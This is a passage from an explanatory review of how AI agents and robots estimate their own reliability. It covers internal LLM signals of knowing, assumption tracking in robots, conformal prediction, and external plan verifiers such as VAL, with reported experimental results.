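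Waiting until the model has reasoned may not solve this. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen2.5-7B at successive points in its solutions and asked whether it could solve the problem. Its answers moved closer to a definite yes or no as the solution grew. But the study compared these answers with the model's final yes or no, not with whether the solution was right, so the result shows only growing certainty. Koriat's proposal about people, that the feeling of knowing increases with the amount of information that comes to mind, would predict the same pattern if it applied to the model.

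All these probes also complicate the claim that an agent needs no separate assessor, because somebody has to mark hundreds of answers and train a classifier to extract the information from inside the model. To support this view, researchers would need to show that the model itself uses such signals.

### Names that a model recognises

The best evidence comes from experiments that change a signal and observe what the model does. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

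They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature they calculated:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature that was active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would have a separation of 0.85. Subtracting the other way identifies features for unknown names. To avoid features that worked only for, say, films, Ferrando and colleagues chose the ones whose *lowest* score across the four categories was highest. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training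 data ended.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, they added a multiple of a feature's direction *d* to the activations:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *d*

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Preventing the model from writing in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature also reduced them slightly. In one case, this change made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

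Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers normally, some of its components attend to the name and extract facts about it. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names, so the signal affects how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it answers. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

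These experiments support the second view in a way the probes could not, because they show that the model's own behaviour depends on the signal, without an outside classifier. The model used the signal less well when asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed this only a little. Liu and colleagues describe related experiments in which models learned from examples to report on their own activations, but only on a small part of what the activations contain.

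Recognising a name is also different from knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models of different sizes, found that models start to recognise names long before they have reliable facts about them. A model may therefore recognise a name and still give a wrong date.

### When knowledge changes and the judgement doesn't

Developers often train a model further to add new facts. Fu and colleagues tested whether the model's judgement of what it can answer changes to match. They trained seven models on factual questions and asked each one, before it answered, whether it could answer correctly. The training made every model more accurate, but it made six of the seven worse at predicting which questions they could answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, while the AUROC of its predictions fell from 0.739 to 0.519,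 barely better than guessing.

They also looked for where the judgement arises, by corrupting the subject of a question and restoring the activations one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the model affected the judgement most, whereas earlier research had found that stored facts matter most about a third of the way through. This difference fits Reder and Ritter's claim that knowing something and feeling that one knows it are different processes, and it suggests why the judgement can fall out of date.

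To remedy this, the researchers saved copies of a model at several stages of an update and trained a separate set of weights to predict which questions each copy could answer. With further training that rewarded suitable answers and refusals, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.809 on new questions, about the same as the best method achieved on the original model. It still classed 43 per cent of the questions it would get wrong as answerable, down from 68 per cent originally.

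The judgement also needed repeated retraining. Over three successive updates, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when Fu and colleagues left it unchanged, but stayed near 0.80 when they retrained it each time. Retraining requires answers marked right or wrong, so an internal signal of this kind still depends on a record of the model's successes and failures.

### Errors that look like memories

A more basic objection is that internal signals may show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual error. In the first, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is little more than a guess. In the second, a model may complete the same sentence about Barack Obama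 with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because it has often seen his name with Chicago.

They sorted errors by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its next-word probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. Of 12,293 completions by Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

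| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Part of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended strongly on attention to the name, so it isn't surprising that attention distinguishes these errors poorly from correct answers. They acknowledge this, and point out that other interventions, on the activations at the name and at the final token, also showed that associated errors closely resemble correct answers.

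Associated errors made up 16 per cent of all errors, but their share was higher for well-known subjects. In the most popular group, 14 per cent of completions were associated errors and 34 per cent were unassociated errors, so nearly 3 in 10 errors were associated. People are likely to ask about these subjects, and a familiarity signal would be most reassuring for them.

Training the model to refuse had similarly uneven results. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new errors of that kind, but also 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new ones. The experiments used two small models and simple factual sentences, and didn't test the confidence a model states in words. Even so, they show that a method can have a high average AUROC and still be poor at detecting the errors that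 look most like knowledge.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, where they found that probes draw on two sources of information. They trained probes to detect errors by 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, so those predictions depended on the link between question and answer. Others hardly changed, even when the probe was given only the answer. The first pattern was more common for popular subjects and the second for obscure ones. Using separate probes for the two patterns improved error detection by up to 10 per cent.

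This shows that internal signals reflect more than the strength of recall, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Associated errors mostly concern popular subjects and depend heavily on the question, and in these errors a false link may be as strong as a true one. An improvement averaged over all errors could come mainly from unassociated errors.

A better reason for hope is that a model may store the right answer as well as the wrong one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models can sometimes recognise an answer that they can't produce, much like a person with a feeling of knowing. If a model writes that Obama was born in Chicago but has also stored Honolulu as his birthplace, the conflict could show up in its activations.

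*D-Score* (2026), which proposes a detector of this kind, acknowledges that an error may leave no trace if the model doesn't represent enough information to recognise it. The block-stacking agent lacks that information if its only rule is that stacked blocks stay put, because nothing in the rule conflicts with the prediction. Cheang and colleagues recommend combining internal signals with outside evidence, such as a document search or a separate fact-checker.

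## Third view: reliability should be judged from past performance and tested assumptions

An internal signal comes from the same system whose knowledge is in doubt, so supporters of the third view prefer that an agent judge itself as an observer would. The agent records how its past attempts turned out and under what conditions, then compares those conditions with the present ones, as the block-stacking agent did with its camera log.

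That agent happened to record the shape of the lower block. A designer who doesn't know in advance that shape matters needs some other way to decide what the agent should record. One way is to have it record whether the assumptions built into its algorithms are true at the time.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

A program that finds blocks by colour works only if the camera reports colours correctly, and a program that plans an arm's path works only if nothing else on the table moves. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, built a method on this observation and called it assumption-alignment tracking. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, extended it and tried it on a real robot. It works as follows:

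1. The designer lists what each algorithm assumes about the robot's sensors, its motors, its surroundings and the algorithm's own output.
2. She writes a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each assumption while the robot runs. Because she may miss some assumptions, she adds a few progress checkers, which measure how much of the task the robot has done and how fast.
3. The robot smooths the results of the alignment checkers, which are noisy: new value = 0.3 × previous value + 0.7 × latest result.
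4. For many moments in past runs, the robot has stored these values together with a stretch factor, which is the time the task still took divided by the time the planner expected it to take.
5. The robot finds the past moments whose values are closest to the present ones. Each gives a forecast: total time = time elapsed + planner's estimate for the rest × stretch factor.
6. Closer matches get more weight. The probability of success is the total weight of the matches that forecast finishing before the deadline.

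Suppose a robot has used 120 of its 300 seconds, and its planner's estimate for the rest is 108 seconds. Three similar moments have stretch factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the 108 seconds by each factor and adding the 120 already used gives totals of about 250, 282 and 336 seconds. Only the first two are within the limit, so the probability of finishing in time is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

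The planner's estimate relies on every assumption holding, much as γ relies on the action model being correct. The stretch factor corrects the estimate using what happened when the same assumptions failed before.

### The block-arranging robot

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a time limit.

| Task | What the experimenters varied | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
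| A simulated robot drives to its charger | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and drift | 82 runs in two mazes | 82 runs in two other mazes |
| A simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal, with a limit on collisions | The robot's beliefs about walls, possible moves, the chance of slipping and rewards | Worlds where at most one belief was wrong | Worlds where two were wrong |
| A real robot arm arranges blocks | Camera hue, saturation, exposure and brightness | 30 runs, 20 of them with altered settings | 30 further runs, divided the same way |

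In the third task, a Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks in the centre of a table. The blocks came in three colours and three shapes, and a ceiling camera showed the robot where they were. Unlike in the blocks world, the robot didn't stack them.

The robot's mapping program assumed that the camera image was up to date, with the expected colours and brightness. It also assumed that the table was flat, rectangular and visible, and that it held all nine blocks, well spaced, with no duplicates or foreign objects. The planner assumed that nothing moved except the arm and the block it was carrying. The control program assumed that the arm moved at its normal speed, that the gripper worked and that the arm hit nothing. Cao and colleagues wrote checkers for nearly all of these assumptions, but not for camera calibration, where errors are hard to detect during a run. The progress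 checkers measured the average time per move, the time since the last move and the share of moves completed.

In all three tasks, the alignment checkers predicted whether a run would succeed earlier than the progress checkers did. With the blocks and the charger, the difference was large in the first half of the run. A camera that sees the whole table can reveal a violated assumption before the robot has lost any time, whereas a progress checker can detect a delay only after it has begun. On the grid, where the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings, accurate predictions came later.

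Two further runs with the blocks show why the method needs both kinds of checker. In one, the experimenters changed the camera's hue and brightness after 54 seconds. The predicted chance of success dropped quickly, and the robot failed. In the other, a person spent the first minute moving each block away as the robot reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, so the alignment checkers kept predicting success. The progress checkers detected the missed grasps and predicted failure within about 30 to 40 seconds. After the person stopped, the robot finished in less than 100 seconds. The progress checkers were slow to raise their predictions again, but a predictor that used both kinds of checker did so sooner.

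### How large the errors were

The first block experiments reported AUROC only as curves over time. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) gave overall figures and compared several ways to improve them. Isotonic regression, shown in the table, is a rescaling method like Platt scaling but can fit any rising curve.

| Method | AUROC, charger | ECE, charger | AUROC, blocks | ECE, blocks |
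|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption tracking | 0.916 | 0.092 | 0.774 | 0.244 |
| Assumption tracking, more training data | 0.985 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.171 |
| Platt scaling | 0.911 | 0.007 | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.918 | 0.013 | 0.774 | 0.031 |
| Second-level assessor | 0.939 | 0.007 | 0.948 | 0.026 |

With the blocks, the stated probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average. Rescaling removed most of this error but did not change discrimination.

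The second-level assessor is another program, which predicts whether the robot's first prediction is *right*. Its AUROC of 0.948 means that the robot could usually tell which of its predictions to distrust. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.886, which measures how well successful runs were separated from failed ones. The program used four inputs: the distance to the nearest past cases, the probability attached to the first prediction, the elapsed time as a share of the predicted total, and the share of the task completed. On the block task, the probability alone gave an AUROC of only 0.574, so the robot's confidence was a poor guide to whether its prediction was right. The share of the task completed gave 0.754 alone, presumably because outcomes are easier to predict near the end.

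The 5,612 test samples from the block task were moments from far fewer runs. Moments from the same run resemble one another, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 5,612 independent samples.

### The cost of listing assumptions

The programs that drove the simulated robot to its charger took about 1,100 lines of code, and the programs that assessed it took more than 2,700. Gautam and colleagues found that the sensor checkers alone discriminated almost as well as the full set, because violations tend to occur together. But they had to build the full set to learn this, and they don't expect the same subset to work for other robots.

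A more serious objection is that nobody can list every assumption. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, point out that an agent doing complex work in the real world may depend on an enormous number of them. They propose adding measures of the agent's decision process, such as how good its solver is and what range of outcomes its model predicts. These measures don't require a list, but they rely on the agent's own model again. The progress checkers are a better safeguard against an unlisted assumption, because the robot's progress will slow when an assumption fails, whether or not anyone listed it.

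### MUSE: learning to predict one's own success

Another way to avoid the list is to let the agent learn to predict which situations lead to success. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built two agents that use such predictions to choose what to do.

The first agent controlled a simulated robot arm in a set of tasks called Meta-World. It was a modified version of Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and what rewards it will receive. Valiente and Pilly added a component that predicts whether the agent will complete its task, and in which fifth of the time limit. The agent then adjusts its internal representation of the situation to raise the predicted chance of success, and acts on the adjusted version. After training on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, it had 20 attempts at each of ten new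 ones, such as pulling a lever. It solved seven of these, while the original Dreamer-v3 solved none.

The AUROC of its predictions on the new tasks was 0.95, compared with 0.63 for Dreamer-v3's estimates of future reward. The 0.63 is hard to interpret, because AUROC can't be calculated without some successes and Dreamer-v3 apparently had none. The 0.95 may overstate how well the agent predicted its successes. Valiente and Pilly pooled the predictions from all ten tasks, so the agent could have scored well just by learning which tasks it could do, without knowing which attempts at a given task would succeed.

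The second agent used a language model, Mistral-7B, to do household chores in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld. At each step, the language model wrote five continuations, and a small network trained on past episodes estimated each one's chance of success. The agent then took the first action of the continuation with the highest estimate. In one episode, when the agent had just picked up a bowl, two continuations that began by picking it up again scored 0.63 and 0.64, and one that went to the sink to wash it scored 0.87.

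Valiente and Pilly tested this agent on 134 new chores, before and after five practice episodes on each.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of its predictions | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of its predictions | 60% | 85% |
| Chores completed | 84% | 90% |
| Chores completed by Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes on past failures | 45% | 51% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Judging by the success rates and episode lengths, a network that always predicted success would have been right about 77 per cent of the time before practice and 85 per cent after. The AUROC of 0.93 is better evidence that the network had learned something.

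The agent's lead over Reflexion is also not clear evidence that self-assessment helps. The agent already completed 84 per cent of the chores when its predictions were poor, and much better predictions raised that figure by only six points. Valiente and Pilly had also fine-tuned its language model on successful episodes, which may account for much of the lead.

### SOFAI: when slower thinking is worth the cost

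An agent can also use its record to decide how much effort to put into a problem, the kind of control that Shakarian found rare. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) proposed an architecture called SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"). A fast solver answers every problem from past experience and gives a confidence level. A metacognitive module then decides whether to accept the answer or call a slower solver that reasons about the problem.

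The module makes a quick check first. It accepts the fast answer if time or memory is short, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise it consults its records of past rewards and costs, and calls the slow solver if:

expected reward of slow solver − expected reward of fast answer > expected cost of slow solver

Suppose actions like the fast solver's answer have averaged 10 points in this situation, and the solver's confidence is 0.6. SOFAI multiplies the two to get an expected reward of 6. If the slow solver has averaged 9 points, it is worth calling as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 3 points. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues describe the multiplication as risk-averse. But if the average of 10 already reflects past failures, multiplying by 0.6 counts the risk twice and overstates the benefit of calling the slow solver.

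The rule needs a record for each kind of problem, and the 2021 proposal assumed enough experience of *exactly* the same problem. Later versions have had to relax this. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) describes a planner whose fast solvers reuse past experience, and reports that it beat leading planners on several measures. In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues), the same architecture made better decisions in a navigation task than either solver alone, while using fewer resources. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) presents a version for language models that depends less on the record. This version tests each answer for correctness, gives the model feedback if the answer falls short, and calls a reasoning model if necessary.

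### A guarantee from past errors

None of these methods guarantees that its probabilities are right. Split conformal prediction, a statistical technique, does give a guarantee, and it requires few assumptions.

Suppose a robot estimates that arranging blocks takes nine seconds per move, and its owner wants a time limit that it will meet in at least 90 per cent of tasks. She sets aside nine past runs that had no part in producing the estimate, and calculates how many seconds each one overran:

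4, 7, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30, 41

A new task needs ten moves, so the estimate is 90 seconds. She adds the largest overrun and gets a limit of 131 seconds. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The new run will have an overrun too, which makes ten in all.
2. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the other nine, its overrun is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.
3. The new run breaks the limit only if its overrun is the largest of the ten, and the probability of that is at most 1 in 10.

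In general, with *n* past runs and a permitted failure rate *α*, she takes the overrun at this position, counting from the smallest:

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

The probability that the new overrun is no larger than this one is at least *k* ÷ (*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. If *k* is greater than *n*, there are too few runs to give any limit. A 90 per cent guarantee needs at least nine runs, and a 99 per cent guarantee at least 99.

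The argument holds even if the robot's estimate is poor. If the estimate were always zero, the overruns would be the full durations of the past runs. The limit would then be the longest of these, perhaps 190 seconds, and the robot would still meet it 90 per cent of the time. A poor model makes the limit less useful but no less reliable. The technique is attractive for self-assessment because its guarantee doesn't depend on the knowledge being assessed.

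It depends instead on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the ten runs was equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The assumption fails if the gripper wears out, if the owner saves the hardest tasks for last, or if she measures the estimate's errors on the same runs that shaped it, because those errors will be too small.

Even when the runs are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average, over possible sets of past runs as well as over new tasks. Nine runs might all happen to go smoothly, and there is about a 13 per cent chance that they will produce a limit that the robot meets less than 80 per cent of the time. With 999 runs, its success rate would almost always be between 87 and 93 per cent.

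The guarantee is also an average over kinds of task. If one task in ten involves slippery blocks, the robot could break its limit on every one of those tasks and still satisfy the guarantee. The owner can calibrate separately for slippery blocks, but only if she has thought of that class.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can accept a task if such a limit is within the deadline, and call a person otherwise. At most 10 per cent of all tasks will then be ones that it accepted and finished late. But if it accepts only one task in five, up to half of the tasks it accepts could be late.

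The best-known robot of this kind is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues presented in 2023. A language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then uses past cases with known right actions to set a probability threshold, so that the actions above it include a right one at a chosen rate. If only one action is above the threshold, the robot performs it, and if there are several, it asks a person to choose. For example, it should ask which bowl is meant if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal one and a plastic one.

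By 2025, researchers were applying conformal thresholds to robots in motion. Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect learns what normal operation looks like from successful runs. It then sets thresholds for each moment of a run, which limit how often successful runs trigger an alarm. This guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures.

### When nothing similar has happened before

A record of past performance is least informative when the present case resembles nothing in it. Cao and colleagues encountered this with the robot that drove to its charger. Its training runs included wheels that drifted slightly. In one later test, the researchers damaged a wheel so badly after a minute that the robot went in circles. The alignment checkers reported the violations immediately, but the robot still predicted that it would arrive in time and was slow to lower its estimate. A search for the most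 similar past cases always returns some, however different they are, and the closest ones here were much milder.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If heavier blocks added 60 seconds to every run, all ten-move tasks would exceed the 131-second limit, and the calculation would not show that the guarantee no longer held.

One reply is to detect novelty first. In *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023) trained detectors only on the checkers' results from normal runs, so nobody had to risk damaging a robot to collect examples of failure. The simplest detector draws the smallest convex region around the normal results and measures how far outside it a new result falls. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.968 in the charger task and 0.932 with the blocks. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the paper gives only each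 detector's best score across many settings.

A novelty alarm shows that the past record may not apply, but it doesn't predict how the agent will perform. In the charger task, the average run took 96 seconds under normal conditions, 105 with an abnormal wheel speed and 254 with camera noise. Both changes were abnormal, but only the noise added much time. A detector can also miss a novelty that its checkers don't measure. A robot that checked only colour, brightness and position would treat the first rounded block as normal.

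In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated delivery robot compares what it observes with what its model predicted. When the two disagree, it reassesses its chances of success rather than concluding from the surprise alone that it is unreliable. This method could detect the rounded block, but only after the block had caused a stack to fall.

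Another reply is that an agent can gather new experience quickly, as MUSE did in five practice episodes per chore. That suits a simulator, where a failed attempt does no harm, but not a robot whose first failure could injure someone.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the assumption of exchangeability with feedback. After each task, the robot updates the failure rate *α* that it uses to calculate the next limit:

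new *α* = old *α* + 0.05 × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the robot broke its limit and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1, each miss lowers *α* by 0.045, which makes the next limit more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.005. If *α* falls to zero or below, the limit becomes infinite, so the robot can't miss it and *α* rises again. If *α* reaches 1 or more, the robot gives no usable limit, which counts as a miss, and *α* falls. Because *α* can't drift far in either direction, the share of misses must stay close to the target over many tasks. If *α* starts at 0.1, the share over 1,000 tasks will be within about 0.02 of the target, even if conditions change without warning.

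This guarantee applies only over the long run. Three misses in a row would lower *α* from 0.1 to −0.035, and the robot's limit would then be infinite for the next eight tasks. Those tasks would count as successes however long they took, which would offset the earlier misses in the average but wouldn't help anyone who had relied on the first three limits.

A robot could instead rehearse an unfamiliar task in simulation. *Can you do this?* (2020) lists this as future work for a robot that answers questions about its own abilities. Rehearsal would help when the task combines familiar actions in a new way. But a simulator that used the planner's own rules would not test those rules any more than a log filled in from γ would.

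## Fourth view: only an independent check can certify a plan

A record of past attempts can show how often similar plans have worked, but not whether this plan contains a mistake. Supporters of the fourth view want a separate procedure to check each plan before the agent acts on it. The agent's confidence then matters much less, because a bad plan should fail the check however sure the agent was.

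### Propose and verify

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They began by noting that a language model takes the same time to produce each word however hard the question is, so they thought it must be retrieving plausible text rather than working through the problem.

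Many researchers hoped that a model could at least correct itself, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this helps only a system that actually reasons. A system that retrieves plausible plans may retrieve equally plausible but mistaken criticisms.

They still valued language models as a source of ideas, and proposed a division of labour:

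1. The language model reads the task and proposes a plan.
2. A translator, which can be the same model, puts the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. "Hard" checkers test whether the plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible. "Soft" checkers judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models.
4. If every hard checker accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

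If the hard checkers are sound, the system never returns a plan that breaks their rules. But it may return no plan, because it can accept a good plan only if the language model generates one.

Anyone who has written out the rules of a task could run a planner instead of using checkers, and Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner is far more efficient where one applies. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran the planner Fast Downward on 600 small blocks-world tasks, and it solved them all in an average of 0.12 seconds. But a planner needs the whole task in its own language, whereas each checker can cover a single aspect, such as the budget for a trip. In one travel-planning test, the best prompting methods for GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on only 0.7 per cent of tasks, and adding checkers raised this about sixfold.

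### How VAL finds the first illegal step

The standard checker for plans written in PDDL is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004. It takes the action model, the task and a proposed plan. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL tests whether each action's preconditions hold when the agent would perform it, and whether the final state satisfies the goal.

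Consider Sussman's anomaly again. C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Suppose a language model proposes a plan that achieves the two goals in the wrong order:

| Step | Proposed action | Preconditions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | on(C, A), clear(C), handempty | All hold |
| 2 | put down C | holding(C) | Holds |
| 3 | pick up A | clear(A), ontable(A), handempty | All hold |
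| 4 | stack A on B | holding(A), clear(B) | Both hold |
| 5 | pick up B | clear(B), ontable(B), handempty | clear(B) is missing |
| 6 | stack B on C | | Not reached |

Step 4 deleted clear(B), so γ is undefined for step 5. VAL rejects the plan and identifies step 5 as the first illegal action. If the plan had stopped after step 4, every action would have been legal, but VAL would still have rejected it because the final state would lack on(B, C).

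This procedure involves no search and no judgement about whether the plan looks sensible. A thousand-step plan takes longer to check than a six-step one, but VAL applies the same exact test at every step.

### When GPT-4 judged its own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) compared VAL with self-criticism on 100 blocks-world tasks. GPT-4 proposed a plan, then judged it in response to a second prompt. If it rejected the plan, its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

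GPT-4 solved 40 of the tasks with a single attempt, 55 with self-criticism and 88 with VAL. In the self-criticism system, GPT-4 accepted 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Its approval was therefore weak evidence that a plan was valid, since about 59 per cent of the plans it accepted were valid, compared with 55 per cent of all the final plans. Treated as confidence ratings, its verdicts have an AUROC of 0.57.

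The high rate of false acceptance is partly due to the loop stopping as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. Invalid plans that GPT-4 rejected were usually replaced by new ones, while those it approved stayed in the count. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also had GPT-4 judge 500 blocks-world plans that were not part of this count. It accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19 per cent) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15 per cent).

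Even a checker with these lower error rates can be unreliable in a loop. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed plan is valid, *t* the chance that the checker accepts a valid plan, and *f* the chance that it accepts an invalid one. If the rounds are independent, then:

P(valid, given accepted) = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *t* = 0.85, *f* = 0.19 and *p* = 0.4, 75 per cent of accepted plans are valid. On harder tasks, where *p* is 0.04, only 16 per cent are, because there are many more invalid plans for each valid one. More rounds make the checker more likely to accept a plan, but don't improve these percentages. With a sound verifier, *f* is zero and every accepted plan is valid, no matter how poor the proposer is.

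Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to other problems. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. The "mystery" blocks world keeps the usual rules but uses misleading names. The table gives the percentage of 100 tasks that GPT-4 solved.

| Task | One attempt | Self-criticism | Sound verifier, reporting the first error | 25 attempts at the same prompt, with a sound verifier |
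|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocks world | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery blocks world | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Self-criticism reduced success on three of the four tasks because GPT-4 rejected correct answers, the opposite of its weakness in 2023. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the loop it was liable to discard a correct answer and be left with a wrong one when the rounds ran out.

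The last column shows that much of the benefit came from a reliable filter, since GPT-4 received no feedback in that condition. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism mattered little, but the blocks world looks like an exception. GPT-4 solved 60 per cent of those tasks when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87 per cent when it also identified the first error.

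Repeated attempts also have a limit. With 15 attempts per task, GPT-4 solved only 68 per cent of the blocks-world tasks. If it had had a 40 per cent chance of success on every task, 15 independent attempts would almost always have included a valid plan. On some tasks, then, GPT-4 must hardly ever have proposed a valid plan, and no filter can help with those.

The same research group repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. It therefore spends more computing time on harder problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that it was doing something closer to reasoning. Of 110 blocks-world tasks that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 24 per cent alone and 98 per cent with a sound verifier. The verifier raised the cost from $52 to $139 because the model had to try again up to seven times.

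### What changed in 2025

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, December 2025) reported that self-criticism could work well without an outside verifier. On 600 tasks with three to five blocks, the success rate of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (October 2024 version) rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent when it criticised its own plans. When VAL gave the feedback instead, the rate was 91.5 per cent.

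The main difference was how they asked for the criticism. The prompt contained the action model and told Gemini to go through every action in the plan, find its preconditions, verify that they held, and write out the resulting state. This is essentially VAL's procedure, carried out in text. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 had received the rules but no procedure for applying them.

Bohnet and colleagues tested how much these instructions mattered by removing them one after another, using 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. Gemini's first plans were valid about 56 per cent of the time in each version.

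| What the criticism prompt contained | Valid plans after up to 10 rounds of criticism |
|---|---|
| The action model, the three-step procedure and an instruction to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The procedure and the instruction | 74.4% |
| The instruction only | 64.0% |
| A general request to evaluate the plan | 57.5% |

With only the general request, self-criticism barely helped, much as in the earlier studies. Gemini also went through fewer rounds, which suggests that it approved bad plans sooner. The procedure made the largest difference, perhaps because a model that has written out "clear(B) is no longer true" is less likely to overlook it at the next step. Voting among five separate criticisms and including worked examples raised the best result to 84.6 per cent.

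These comparisons hold the model constant, so they are better evidence about the prompt than a comparison with GPT-4 would be. The method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent and GPT-4o's from 42.8 to 64.2 per cent, but did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B in the blocks world. In a test with up to seven blocks, Gemini reached 79.5 per cent by itself and 92.7 per cent with VAL. Its most common error was still accepting an invalid plan.

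The result also helps to show what kind of independence a check needs. The same model produced and checked each plan, so the check was not independent in the sense Kambhampati and colleagues wanted. But many bad plans come from a slip, such as forgetting that a block is covered, and a second pass that recalculates every state can catch it. In Brauer's terms, the second pass corrects a faulty episode of reasoning rather than a faulty type of reasoning.

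A model may also represent more about a plan's validity than its output shows. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on example plans and found that probes could separate valid from invalid actions even in models whose output probabilities separated them poorly.

### Newer models and the value of a guarantee

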